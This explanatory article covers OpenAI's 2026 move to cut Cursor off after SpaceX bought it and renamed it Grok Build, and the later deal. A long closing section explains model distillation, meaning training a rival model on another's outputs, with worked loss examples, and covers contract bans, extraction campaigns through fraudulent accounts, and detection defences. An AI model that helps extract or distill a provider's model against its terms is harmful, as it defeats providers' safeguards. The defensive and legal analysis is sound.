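# OpenAI's reversal on Cursor: why its models stay in SpaceX's Grok Build

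## What is Grok Build, and how did Cursor come to belong to SpaceX?

Grok Build is SpaceX's AI coding tool, which was called Cursor until 30 November 2026. On 28 August, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of the tool, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. That date passed without a shutoff, and on 2 December the two companies announced an agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in Grok Build and widens access to Astra, OpenAI's newest model line.

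The quarrel mattered to programmers because Cursor gave them models from several companies. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI and Grok Build (Formerly Cursor) Can Be Friends Again*, describes it as a popular environment for software developers that offered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all competitors of SpaceX.

### How a coding tool handles a request

Suppose an online shop has a test, a small program that checks whether the checkout adds sales tax, and the test fails. A developer opens the project in the coding tool, picks a model from a menu and types "fix this failing test".

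The model works out the answer. It is a large neural network, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, that takes in text and puts out text. It usually runs in a distant data centre and can't access the developer's files on its own. The harness is the software around the model that gives it files, tools and instructions and carries out its actions. For the failing test, the harness combines the developer's sentence with some of the project's code, a set of standing instructions and a list of available tools. It sends all this to the model through the model maker's API (application programming interface), the channel by which one company's software can use another's.

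The model's first reply is usually a tool call rather than a fix. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names an action, such as running the test. The harness carries out the action, adds the error message to the bundle and sends everything back to the model. The next three replies may be tool calls to search the project for the word "tax", read one file and change two lines. The harness makes the change and runs the test again. This loop continues until the test passes. The model then returns an ordinary closing message, and the developer reviews the changed lines.

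The tools in that list are fairly plain. The programmer Simon Willison looked through the code of the earlier Grok Build terminal tool, a separate product that SpaceX's AI unit launched before the renaming. He found tools for listing folders, searching, reading and editing files, and running commands. Some were ported from OpenAI's coding agent Codex and others from a rival agent, OpenCode. According to WhyOps' *Grok Build review*, the same product by default proposes a step-by-step plan and changes no files until the developer approves it.

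The harness and the model are separate programs connected by an API, so a developer can switch models without changing anything else. This also means the model's maker can cut off API access without shutting down the harness.

One request can take dozens of these round trips, and the model's maker typically charges by the amount of text that goes in and out. Who pays depends on the route:

- **Managed access.** The developer pays the maker of the coding tool, and the toolmaker pays the model's maker under a contract between the two companies.
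- **Own-key access**, or "bring your own key". The developer opens a paid account with the model's maker, copies a secret code from that account into the tool's settings, and pays for the usage directly.

*Grok for cursor?*, an old thread on Cursor's user forum, describes both routes. According to one reply, Grok 2 was already part of the subscription, and people on the free plan could try adding it themselves in the settings tab. OpenAI's August notice concerned its contract with Cursor, so it applied to managed access. The market research firm IDC (2026) wrote in September that developers could still use supported OpenAI models through their own keys after a shutoff.

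### Cursor before SpaceX

Four MIT students, Michael Truell, Aman Sanger, Sualeh Asif and Arvid Lunnemark, founded the startup Anysphere in early 2022 and released their first product in March 2023, according to Blockport's *SpaceX gets option to buy AI coding firm Cursor for $60B*. They had started with autocomplete for mechanical engineers' design software, but found that market stagnant and its training data scarce, according to Contrary Research. By mid-2022 they had turned to programming, where GitHub Copilot, the best-known assistant, was a plug-in for other companies' editors and had improved only slowly.

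Anysphere built Cursor as a whole editor, starting from a copy of VS Code, Microsoft's free code editor, which it then developed separately (a "fork"). The financial data firm PitchBook (2026) attributes Cursor's popularity to its interface and its "model agnosticism", meaning that it did not tie users to one maker's models. The Next Web's *Cursor is building a Claude Cowork rival* also attributes Cursor's rise to this neutrality, since developers could choose whichever of Claude, GPT, Google's Gemini or Cursor's own model best suited each task. In its August notice, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it had worked with Cursor for "nearly four years", so the work began before Cursor's first release.

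The venture investor Tunguz (2026) pointed out in April that Cursor had millions of developers but relied on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all sold competing products, and that this reliance put pressure on its margins. According to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code overtook Cursor in annualised revenue in late 2025. Claude Code also led developers to expect an agent that does a whole task from the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands, rather than help inside an editor. Cursor declared a state of emergency and prioritised training its own model.

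About six months before the April 2026 deal, Cursor had launched Composer, a coding model that it trained on data from its own users. To build on it, Cursor needed computing power on the scale of its suppliers', which SpaceX could offer.

### The purchase

SpaceX began making AI models only in February 2026, when it took over xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, in an all-stock merger. Doolpa's *SpaceX Strikes $60B Option Deal to Acquire Cursor* (2026) puts the combined company's value at about $1.25 trillion. The former xAI became SpaceX's AI unit, which news reports call SpaceXAI or, more recently, SpaceXSI. It had huge data centres but too few users. Tunguz found that Grok traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, had dropped 90% from its 2025 peak.

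On 19 April Anysphere granted SpaceX an exclusive call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy the company. That date comes from the later merger agreement, which Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* examined. SpaceX announced the deal two days later, with a purchase price of $60 billion. According to technology analysts at ABI Research, SpaceX had 30 days from its upcoming stock market listing to use the option. Meanwhile, Cursor could train its next model, Composer 2.5, on Colossus, the AI unit's supercomputer.

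The April deal also contained a $10 billion term. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) reported SpaceX's announcement that it could either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for the companies' work together. PitchBook described the $10 billion as a payment for consulting work that also served as a record breakup fee. That fits the announcement better than Tunguz's view that it was the price of the option, because a buyer pays for an option whether or not it uses it, and here the $10 billion was the alternative to buying.

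The size of any breakup fee is less certain. Fortune (2026) found a $1.5 billion termination fee for Cursor in SpaceX's share prospectus in May. The two figures would be consistent if most of the $10 billion was payment for joint work and only a small part was a penalty for walking away, but that is a guess. The business outlet Capital Brief reported that under the June purchase agreement, SpaceX would owe a separate $10 billion if the purchase collapsed in certain circumstances, and $4 billion if it failed on antitrust grounds. The purchase went through, so on the reported terms SpaceX owed neither the April alternative nor the June fees.

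SpaceX listed its shares in June and took up the option within days. Kirkland & Ellis, Cursor's law firm, dates the announcement to 16 June in *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). Under the deal, Anysphere's owners would receive only SpaceX shares, with no cash.

SpaceX and Cursor released a joint model, Grok 4.5, on 8 July, before the purchase was complete. SpaceX told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it had trained the model "alongside Cursor" for coding and other agentic work. Musk called it "Opus-class", after Anthropic's Claude Opus models, but faster and cheaper. The Information, however, wrote that a model for coding and agentic tasks was "hardly novel" by then. Cursor was now helping to build a competitor to OpenAI's models while still selling access to them.

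The purchase took effect on 14 August. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, reports that each Anysphere share became 9.7142 SpaceX shares, in a deal that valued Anysphere at $60 billion. In its accounts, SpaceX recorded a purchase price of $42.5 billion, plus $23.4 billion in share awards that employees earn by continuing to work there. Together these come to almost $66 billion, so the $60 billion is best understood as the valuation used to set the exchange ratio. 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on SpaceX's filings, explains the figure the same way and adds that Cursor earned $608 million in revenue between completion and the end of September.

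Cursor kept its name for the moment. On the day the deal closed, it told customers in a note that access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" (the chips that train and run AI models) would bring them stronger models at lower cost, as quoted in The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. OpenAI's notice followed two weeks later.

### The renaming

SpaceX's AI unit had already used the name Grok Build for a terminal tool it launched in May, at first only for subscribers paying $300 a month or more for Grok. In the comments under Slashdot's *Elon Musk's xAI Launches 'Grok Build', Its First AI Coding Agent* (2026), one reader who paid $20 a month for Cursor asked why anyone would spend 15 times as much to test Musk's version.

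On 30 November SpaceX put both products under the Grok Build name. The Cursor desktop app became the Grok Build desktop app, and the terminal tool became its companion. The terminal tool kept its interface but now runs on Cursor's harness, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), and it accepts models from Anthropic and Google as well as several open-weight models, which anyone can download. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, also credits the harness with making Cursor popular and reports that it survived the change.

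According to *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026), the logo, the editor, developers' existing agent sessions and support for other companies' models also remain. SpaceX announced no price changes. From 7 December, teams that call the agent from workplace apps such as Slack or GitHub have to type @Build instead of @Cursor.

SpaceX also said that it had rewritten the product from scratch and made it three to ten times faster, but the details are more modest. The main change is to the Agents Window, where developers manage several agents at once. The window is still in open beta. SpaceX says it responds three times as fast as before and no longer relies on VS Code's internals. According to the company, a small team expected the rewrite to take months but did it in weeks with help from the tool's own agents.

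Pearl, citing a Business Insider report on the rebrand, wrote that some people in the business met the new name with "puzzlement and derision". Ehsan objected that developers had liked Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between models, and that naming the product after one company's model can look like lock-in. Truell, who now runs AI software at SpaceX's AI unit, replied in effect that the company was "continuing to double down" on model choice. This commentary all dates from the first few days and includes no figures on how many users left or stayed.

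The promise of choice was hard to judge at the time because OpenAI's place in the product was unsettled. Cursor's access to OpenAI's models had continued past 12 November under a temporary extension with no announced end, but Faisal wrongly wrote on 1 December that OpenAI had already cut Cursor off. The agreement came the next day.

### Timeline

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| February | SpaceX takes over xAI, the maker of the Grok models |
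| 19 April | Anysphere grants SpaceX the option to buy it; SpaceX announces the deal on 21 April |
| May | SpaceX's AI unit launches the earlier Grok Build terminal tool |
| 16 June | SpaceX announces that it will use the option, for $60 billion in shares |
| 8 July | SpaceX and Cursor release Grok 4.5 |
| 14 August | SpaceX completes the purchase |
| 28 August | OpenAI gives notice that it will stop supplying Cursor |
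| 12 November | The proposed shutoff date passes and access continues |
| 30 November | SpaceX renames Cursor Grok Build |
| 2 December | OpenAI and SpaceX announce their new agreement |

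## Why did OpenAI decide in August 2026 to stop supplying Cursor?

OpenAI's stated reason was that it did not trust Cursor's new owner, SpaceX. In its notice of Friday, 28 August, OpenAI wrote that it could not "be confident that SpaceX will use our technology within our terms of service", given its experience with Elon Musk's other companies. OpenAI acted when it did because SpaceX's purchase had given it a right to cancel its contract with Cursor, and it would lose that right if it waited too long.

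Some observers saw other motives. According to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), the move would strengthen Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*, by Shah and Kalia of Reuters, described the move as an escalation of the feud between Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

### What OpenAI announced

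OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to "wind down" its contract to supply Cursor and proposed 12 November as the end date. Developers could keep using the OpenAI models already in Cursor until then. OpenAI wrote that it was giving "the maximum notice provided by our contract" so that developers would have access for as long as possible.

OpenAI would not supply Cursor with any future models, so the cutoff had in effect already begun for anyone who wanted the latest one. OpenAI's newest models at the time belonged to the GPT-5.6 family, and Astra was due next. OpenAI wrote that it had "a new level of accountability" for making sure that customers used Astra within its terms. It did not explain what allowed it to withhold new models while the contract was still running, but presumably the contract did not require it to offer Cursor every new model on release.

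OpenAI also explained why it needed to trust SpaceX. It wrote that with a partner that large, it typically relies on a custom contract to make sure the partner follows its terms of service and to keep the integration safe at scale. Under managed access, OpenAI depends on the toolmaker to follow the terms for all the traffic it passes on. Even a carefully written contract gives OpenAI little protection if it expects the toolmaker's owner to ignore contracts.

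### How the change-of-control clause worked

A company usually keeps its contracts when another company buys it. Without a special term in the contract, OpenAI would have kept supplying Cursor as part of SpaceX under a deal negotiated when Cursor was an independent startup.

A change-of-control clause prevents this by letting a supplier cancel the contract if its customer is sold. Suppose a mill sells flour to a bakery under a long contract, and a rival mill buys the bakery. The clause gives the first mill a limited time after the sale, say 90 days, to cancel. If it doesn't cancel by then, it loses that right and has to keep supplying its rival's bakery until the contract ends.

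OpenAI said its agreement with Cursor gave it "a limited time window to cancel it after a change of control". It did not say how long the window was, and the contract is not public, but the dates allow a guess.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Completion, 14 August | Notice, 28 August | 14 |
| Notice, 28 August | Proposed shutoff, 12 November | 76 |
| Completion, 14 August | Proposed shutoff, 12 November | 90 |

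Contracts often use 90-day periods, and 76 days would be an unusual length, so OpenAI most likely had up to 90 days after the change of control to end the contract. This would also fit OpenAI's remark that it was holding the cancellation "to the latest date we can". But this is an inference, and a 75-day notice period would fit almost as well if supply ran through 11 November and stopped the next day.

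If the 90-day reading is right, the length of OpenAI's "maximum notice" depended on how quickly it acted. Notice on 14 August would have given developers the full 90 days, but OpenAI took two weeks to decide, so they got two weeks less. The maximum was also only what OpenAI could give on its own. The two companies could agree on a later date, and they did so in November with the temporary extension.

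The clause helps explain why OpenAI acted before SpaceX had done anything wrong with Cursor. If OpenAI had waited to see how the new owner behaved, it would have missed the deadline for using the clause. It would then probably have had to show that SpaceX had broken the contract or wait for the contract to run out. Giving notice preserved OpenAI's option to end the contract while the companies talked.

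### Did Twitter break a contract with OpenAI?

OpenAI gave two reasons for its distrust. The older one concerns Twitter, which Musk bought in October 2022 and later renamed X and made part of SpaceX. OpenAI wrote that after the purchase Twitter "broke the terms of our contract (alongside many others)". It did not describe the contract but linked to a New York Times report of 27 April 2023.

Fox Business' *Elon Musk ramps up AI efforts as he warns of pitfalls* summarizes the Times report. Two unnamed people told the Times that OpenAI was licensing Twitter's data for about $2 million a year to help build ChatGPT. Musk learned of the arrangement, thought OpenAI was paying too little and cut off its access.

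Musk had already confirmed part of this in a December 2022 tweet, reproduced in *Elon Musk's history with OpenAI* (Mollman, 2022). He wrote that he had just learned of OpenAI's access to Twitter's database and had "put that on pause for now". But he gave a different reason, saying he wanted to understand OpenAI's governance and revenue plans, and he complained that OpenAI was no longer open-source or nonprofit.

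There is good evidence that OpenAI had a paid licence and that Musk stopped the data. It is less clear whether this broke the contract, because the terms are not public and neither Fox Business' summary nor Musk's tweet settles the question. If the licence let Twitter suspend access at short notice, Musk may have been within his rights. If OpenAI had paid for a fixed term and Twitter stopped halfway because its new owner disliked the price, that would ordinarily be a breach.

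The episode also does not closely match OpenAI's worry about Cursor. Twitter was supplying OpenAI in that deal, and Musk's company withheld its own data rather than misusing OpenAI's technology. The case is relevant to whether Musk will honour an agreement he has come to dislike, which is a fair question for a business partner, but it is weak evidence about how SpaceX would treat OpenAI's models.

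OpenAI's second reason is more relevant. Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. According to IDC, xAI did so by training Grok on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

### OpenAI did not accuse Cursor

OpenAI's complaint was about what Twitter allegedly did after Musk bought it, but some of the coverage confused who had done what. *‘Violated previous contract’* (The Week, 2026) reported that OpenAI had said SpaceX itself previously broke a contract with it. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) described the breach as "SpaceX's acquisition of Twitter", although Musk, not SpaceX, bought Twitter.

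The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* correctly attributes the alleged violations to companies that Musk owned, such as X and xAI. Both are now part of SpaceX, which probably caused the confusion.

Cursor, an OpenAI customer for nearly four years, stood to lose its supply because of who had bought it. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of anything and wrote that it had "enormous respect" for Cursor's team and product. IDC also pointed out that nobody had accused Cursor of misusing OpenAI's models.

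### How Truell and Musk replied

Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell wrote on X that he was sorry to see OpenAI's plan to block Cursor's users "in three months" (the exact period was 76 days). According to Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026), he called Cursor "one of the very first users of OpenAI" and said it was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter. He also said that OpenAI's models made up about 5% of Cursor's user traffic.

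That figure suggests that Cursor could manage without OpenAI, but it is not clear what Truell was counting. Suppose 1,000 developers send 100 requests each, and 5% of all requests go to OpenAI's models. Those 5,000 requests could come from 50 developers who use nothing else, in which case a shutoff would force those few to change how they work or leave. They could also come from all 1,000 developers sending five each, perhaps for the hardest problems, and then a shutoff would be a small nuisance for everyone.

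"Traffic" might also mean the amount of text or the number of users. Long tasks take more round trips, so a model that developers pick for them will have a larger share of the text than of the tasks. It is also unclear which period the figure covers and whether it includes developers who use their own keys. None of this makes the number wrong, but Truell had reasons to prefer a low one, since he needed to reassure customers and was negotiating with OpenAI at the time.

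Constantin also thought OpenAI had less leverage than it seemed, because Cursor already offered Grok 4.5 on every plan. Cursor had other suppliers too, and within hours Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

Musk replied early on Saturday, "I couldn't care less." Shah and Kalia report that he also called Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, "untrustworthy" and repeated his charge that they "stole an open source nonprofit". His reply is hard to reconcile with that of his own executive, who evidently cared enough to open talks. IDC thought Musk's remark understated the stakes.

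### Musk's lawsuits against OpenAI

The charge about the nonprofit comes from a long quarrel. Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its early days and left its board in 2018, according to the Daily Journal. In August 2024 he sued Altman, OpenAI and others, claiming they had betrayed the organisation's nonprofit mission to enrich themselves. Shah and Kalia put the claim at $150 billion, while The Decoder (2026) put it at $134 billion.

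The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk's side portrayed Altman as a liar, and OpenAI argued that Musk had wanted control of the company. In May a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case.

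OpenAI won because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. According to The Decoder, the jurors answered only the questions about the statute of limitations and did not rule on his allegations. Musk called the verdict a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested he would struggle there, because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

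Musk's companies had also brought other cases. In June a federal judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had stolen its trade secrets. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that the judge found xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take them. Another suit named both Apple and OpenAI. Apple settled, and in September the judge refused to let OpenAI see the terms, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026). So Cursor's new owner was still suing OpenAI when OpenAI gave notice in August.

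### Was distrust the real reason?

The feud surely made the decision easier. OpenAI named Musk personally and cited the Twitter episode, which supports a case against Musk more than a case about model misuse. But the feud does not explain the timing very well. Musk and Altman had been at odds for years, and SpaceX had announced its option on Cursor in April, just before the trial. OpenAI kept supplying Cursor through the trial and through the release of Grok 4.5 in July. It gave notice two weeks after the purchase closed, when the clause first allowed it to leave on that ground. It then chose the latest shutoff date it said it could, which a company trying to do the most harm probably would not have done.

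The later agreement is also evidence against the feud as the main cause. Pearl noted in December that the two chief executives still did not get along when their companies made the deal. If their hostility had been enough to end the supply in August, it should have prevented the new contract.

IDC's commercial explanation is stronger. Codex is OpenAI's own harness for its models, and Cursor was a leading alternative. With Cursor gone from the managed market, developers who wanted a harness built to work well with OpenAI's best models would have had more reason to choose Codex. IDC thought this helped explain why OpenAI was willing to give up its revenue from Cursor.

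SpaceX had also made clear that it meant to catch up with its AI competitors. When it agreed to buy Cursor in June, Fortune (2026) described the goal as a coding agent that could compete with Codex, Claude Code and others. On the day the purchase closed, Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. If OpenAI had kept supplying its best models, it would have been helping a rival.

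Competition between Cursor and Codex can't fully explain the decision, because the two products competed before the sale as well and OpenAI still supplied Cursor. OpenAI also seems to have had little to gain. If its models really made up only 5% of Cursor's traffic, few developers would have had to move to Codex, although those few might have been heavy users.

Developers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own keys, which fits distrust somewhat better than a plan to push people towards Codex. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to deny Cursor its models, it would have tried to close that route too. IDC thought that a direct contract with each developer could make it easier for OpenAI to trace misuse and enforce its terms. Distrust does not fully explain why OpenAI would have left this route open, however, because the model's answers would still have passed through software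 that SpaceX owned.

OpenAI's commercial motive and its distrust are hard to separate. OpenAI had little reason to fear what an independent Cursor would do with its models' outputs, at least while Cursor was mainly a customer. Once the maker of Grok owned Cursor, those outputs could help a direct competitor. That gave OpenAI a business reason to withhold them, and it already had a sworn admission that the competitor had broken its terms before. The change of owner is probably the best single explanation of the August decision. How much weight OpenAI gave to protecting Codex is unknown because its deliberations are not public.

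## How could a rival learn from the output of OpenAI's models?

A rival could use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. The rival needs only the answers that the stronger model gives its customers, not its weights (the billions of numbers that make up the network) or its training data. By August 2026 SpaceX owned both Grok and a coding tool that steadily received answers from OpenAI's models. IDC thought this gave OpenAI reason to ask whether those answers could help train a competing model.

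AI companies use distillation to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, and Anthropic called it "widely used and legitimate" in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model in training the student. A company that wants to distill a teacher first gathers a large set of prompts, such as requests to fix a failing test. It sends them to the teacher through the API and saves the answers. It then removes duplicates and answers that are wrong or badly formatted. Wrong answers are easy to find in code, since a program can run each answer and throw out the ones that fail.

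The company then trains the student to reproduce the answers that remain. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. During training, software feeds the student a prompt and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and checks how much probability the student gives to the token that the teacher wrote next. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the student's loss is

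loss = − [ ln q(y₁ | x) + ln q(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln q(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ]

where q is the student's probability for a token, given everything that comes before it. The loss is zero if the student gives a probability of 1 to every token the teacher wrote, and it rises as those probabilities fall. Training adjusts the student's weights in small steps to lower the average loss over the whole collection.

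All of this works with text alone. If the company can also see the teacher's probabilities, it can train the student to match them, including those for tokens that the teacher did not pick. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(i) × ln( p(i) / q(i) )

p(i) is the teacher's probability for token i, q(i) is the student's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Suppose both models are completing a line of an online shop's checkout code and only three tokens are plausible.

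| Next token | Teacher (p) | Student (q) | p × ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| tax | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.392 |
| fee | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.139 |
| discount | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.069 |

The total is about 0.18 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Training lowers this divergence. If the student's probabilities move to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, it falls to about 0.02, and it reaches zero only when all three match the teacher's.

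With text alone, the student would see only one token from this step, most likely "tax", and not the probabilities the teacher gave the other two. Over many answers to the same prompt, "tax" would appear about 70% of the time, "fee" 20% and "discount" 10%, and the student's average loss would be lowest if it predicted those same probabilities. So the student can in principle learn the teacher's probabilities from text, but it needs many more examples.

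An ordinary API customer usually receives only text. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) notes that companies generally offer their proprietary models only as "black-box APIs". Returning the probability of every possible token would add tens of thousands of numbers or more to each token of output. A coding tool doesn't need these probabilities, and they would make the model easier to copy. Some services have offered probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens.

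### Why a coding tool's records are valuable

When a coding agent works on a failing test, it leaves a record of the developer's request, the model's plan, its searches, the files it opened, the lines it changed and the result of each test run. A student model that trains on many such records can learn both how to approach a task and what the finished code should look like. It can learn, for example, to search for the word "tax" before editing anything, or to read an error message and try again.

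These records also contain evidence of how good the answers were. If the test passed at the end, the answer was probably good, and the developer keeping the change is further evidence. A company that distills from ordinary chat needs another way to tell good answers from bad ones.

IDC made a similar point in September. It wrote that Cursor could generate a large, concentrated stream of OpenAI outputs from code generation, debugging, code review and tool use, and that these could be valuable for training Grok, especially if Cursor got access to Astra. Unlike an outside distiller, the owner of a coding tool doesn't have to invent prompts, because developers write them about real problems and pay for the answers.

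Under managed access, the developer's request and the relevant code go to the toolmaker's servers, which forward them to OpenAI under the toolmaker's account. OpenAI's answer comes back through the same servers, so the toolmaker can technically save both sides of the exchange.

A toolmaker may still see a model's answers when users supply their own keys, because the harness has to read each answer. Cursor said on its security page in 2025 that requests went through its servers even when users supplied their own keys, because the servers put together the final prompt. If Grok Build still works this way, SpaceX's servers handle the same material whether or not users supply their own keys. How much of that material the toolmaker may store or train on depends on its contracts and its users' privacy settings.

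### What Musk said under oath

Musk testified in Oakland on 30 April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, that distillation meant using one AI model to train another. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether xAI had done that with OpenAI. Musk said that AI companies generally did, and answered "Partly" when Savitt asked whether that was a yes.

This account comes from another website's repost of WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI's Models to Train Its Own*, which gives the exchange only "as best as WIRED could capture it". Two other reports agree on the main point. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) says Musk admitted that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an article from the law firm Beck Reed Riden, also quotes the word "partly" and mentions audible gasps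 in the courtroom.

Savitt then asked whether xAI had used OpenAI's technology in any way in its development. Musk said, "It is standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI." A company validates its model by comparing the model's answers with another system's to find mistakes. Unlike distillation, this doesn't require training on the other system's answers. Both activities involve sending many prompts and saving the replies, so they look much the same from outside. Beck Reed Riden expects companies accused of distillation to claim validation as a defence, since it is hard to prove that saved answers were used for training rather than testing.

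Musk had defined distillation as training before he agreed that xAI had partly done it, so his second answer does not cancel the first. But in the reported exchange he did not say which Grok model was involved, when this happened or how much data was used.

In its August notice, OpenAI went slightly further than these reports by writing that Musk had admitted that xAI "had violated OpenAI's terms of service". It linked to a Forbes article whose headline described an admission that xAI had distilled OpenAI data. In the exchange WIRED recorded, Musk admitted the practice but did not discuss the terms. OpenAI inferred the violation from that admission, which is reasonable if xAI had agreed to terms like OpenAI's current ones, since Grok plainly competes with OpenAI's models.

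### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI's standard contract for business customers gives them ownership of the output but limits how they can use it. Clause 3.3(e) of the May 2025 version forbids customers to use output, or let their own users use it, to develop AI models "that compete with OpenAI's products and services". A separate clause prohibits "model extraction or stealing attacks".

The contract has two exceptions. A customer may use output to train a model that mainly sorts or classifies data, such as a spam filter, if the customer does not distribute or sell that model. A customer may also use output to customise OpenAI's own models through its fine-tuning service. Training a general coding model like Grok fits neither exception.

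SpaceX's AI unit has similar rules for Grok, as OpenAI pointed out in its notice. In May 2026, xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) did not let business customers "distill model behavior", use the output to train AI models or use the service to help develop a competing product. The unit rewrote the contract in October, and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) bars customers from using output "to train any foundation models, large language models, or other artificial intelligence systems" unless their order form allows it. That is stricter than OpenAI's rule, which covers only competing models.

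These are OpenAI's standard terms, and its custom contract with Cursor may have differed. But the standard terms help explain why a change of owner matters. They let a customer's affiliates, meaning companies under the same ownership, use OpenAI's services through the customer's account, and make the customer responsible for what those affiliates do. Before August 2026, Cursor and the maker of Grok were separate companies working together, but after the purchase they would have counted as affiliates.

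OpenAI could suspend service to a customer it caught breaking the rule, end the contract if the customer did not fix the breach within 30 days, and ask a court to stop the misuse. Damages are less certain, because the standard contract normally caps them at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, which could be much less than a competing model is worth. The cap does not apply to wilful misconduct, so OpenAI would want to show that the copying was deliberate.

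Without a contract, OpenAI would have to rely on less settled law. Beck Reed Riden explains that US trade secret law allows people to buy a product and study how it works, and a court might see queries to a public API in the same way. But in 2020 an appeals court ruled on a case in which a company's competitors used a bot to collect more than 43 million of its insurance quotes in four days. The court held that taking quotes on that scale could be improper, even though each one was public. The comparison would be weaker for a coding tool, where the answers arrive because real developers asked for them, so the contract is more important to OpenAI.

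### How much can a student learn?

Experiments show that distillation can transfer much of a model's ability, at least for tasks with answers that are easy to check. In a January 2025 paper, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek described using its reasoning model R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples, then training a much smaller model, the 32-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen, to imitate them. The smaller model then solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead gave the same small model extensive trial-and-error training without R1's examples, it solved only 47.0%.

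DeepSeek was distilling its own model, so its examples included R1's full reasoning, the long text in which the model works through a problem before giving its final answer. A competitor distilling OpenAI's models would lack this advantage because OpenAI hides most of their reasoning from customers.

Small collections of outputs can also be useful. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences against distillation, cites open projects such as Stanford's Alpaca as evidence that small models can gain substantial abilities from the outputs of proprietary ones. According to the study, this may take a few thousand queries and cost tens of dollars. That is plausible for teaching a small model a narrow skill or a style of answering, but not for copying a whole frontier model.

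The gap between the reported costs of GPT-5 and DeepSeek's R1 shows little about how much distillation saved. OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek built R1 partly by distillation, and Beck Reed Riden compares R1's cost of about $6 million with the more than $2 billion that GPT-5 reportedly cost to develop. But the R1 figure covers only the computing for training, while the GPT-5 figure covers development as a whole.

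It is also uncertain what student models learn. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Lippmann and Yang that much of the improvement in distilled models' reasoning came from copying the teacher's style. A student might learn to split a problem into steps and check its work without learning many new facts. This may be less of a limitation for a coding agent, because good habits such as running the tests after each change are a large part of the skill.

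None of these results measures how much Grok could gain from OpenAI's models. Grok is already a large model with its own coding data, and a strong model gains less from training on the output of one that is only slightly better. OpenAI's newest models would be the most useful to a competitor, which fits OpenAI's decision to withhold those from Cursor first.

### How model makers detect and prevent it

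Most of the public evidence on detection comes from campaigns by outsiders. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. It described billions of tokens taken from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, so SpaceX's AI unit has its own reasons to want rules against distillation enforced.

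Monitoring has improved since then, according to the companies that do it. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated, on early evidence, that the data distillers collect had fallen by around 90 to 99%. If a campaign would otherwise have collected 16 million exchanges, a 90% cut would leave 1.6 million and a 99% cut 160,000. Even 160,000 is far more than the few thousand queries in *DistillGuard*, though probably too few to copy a frontier model's full range of abilities. Anthropic can count only the campaigns it knows about.

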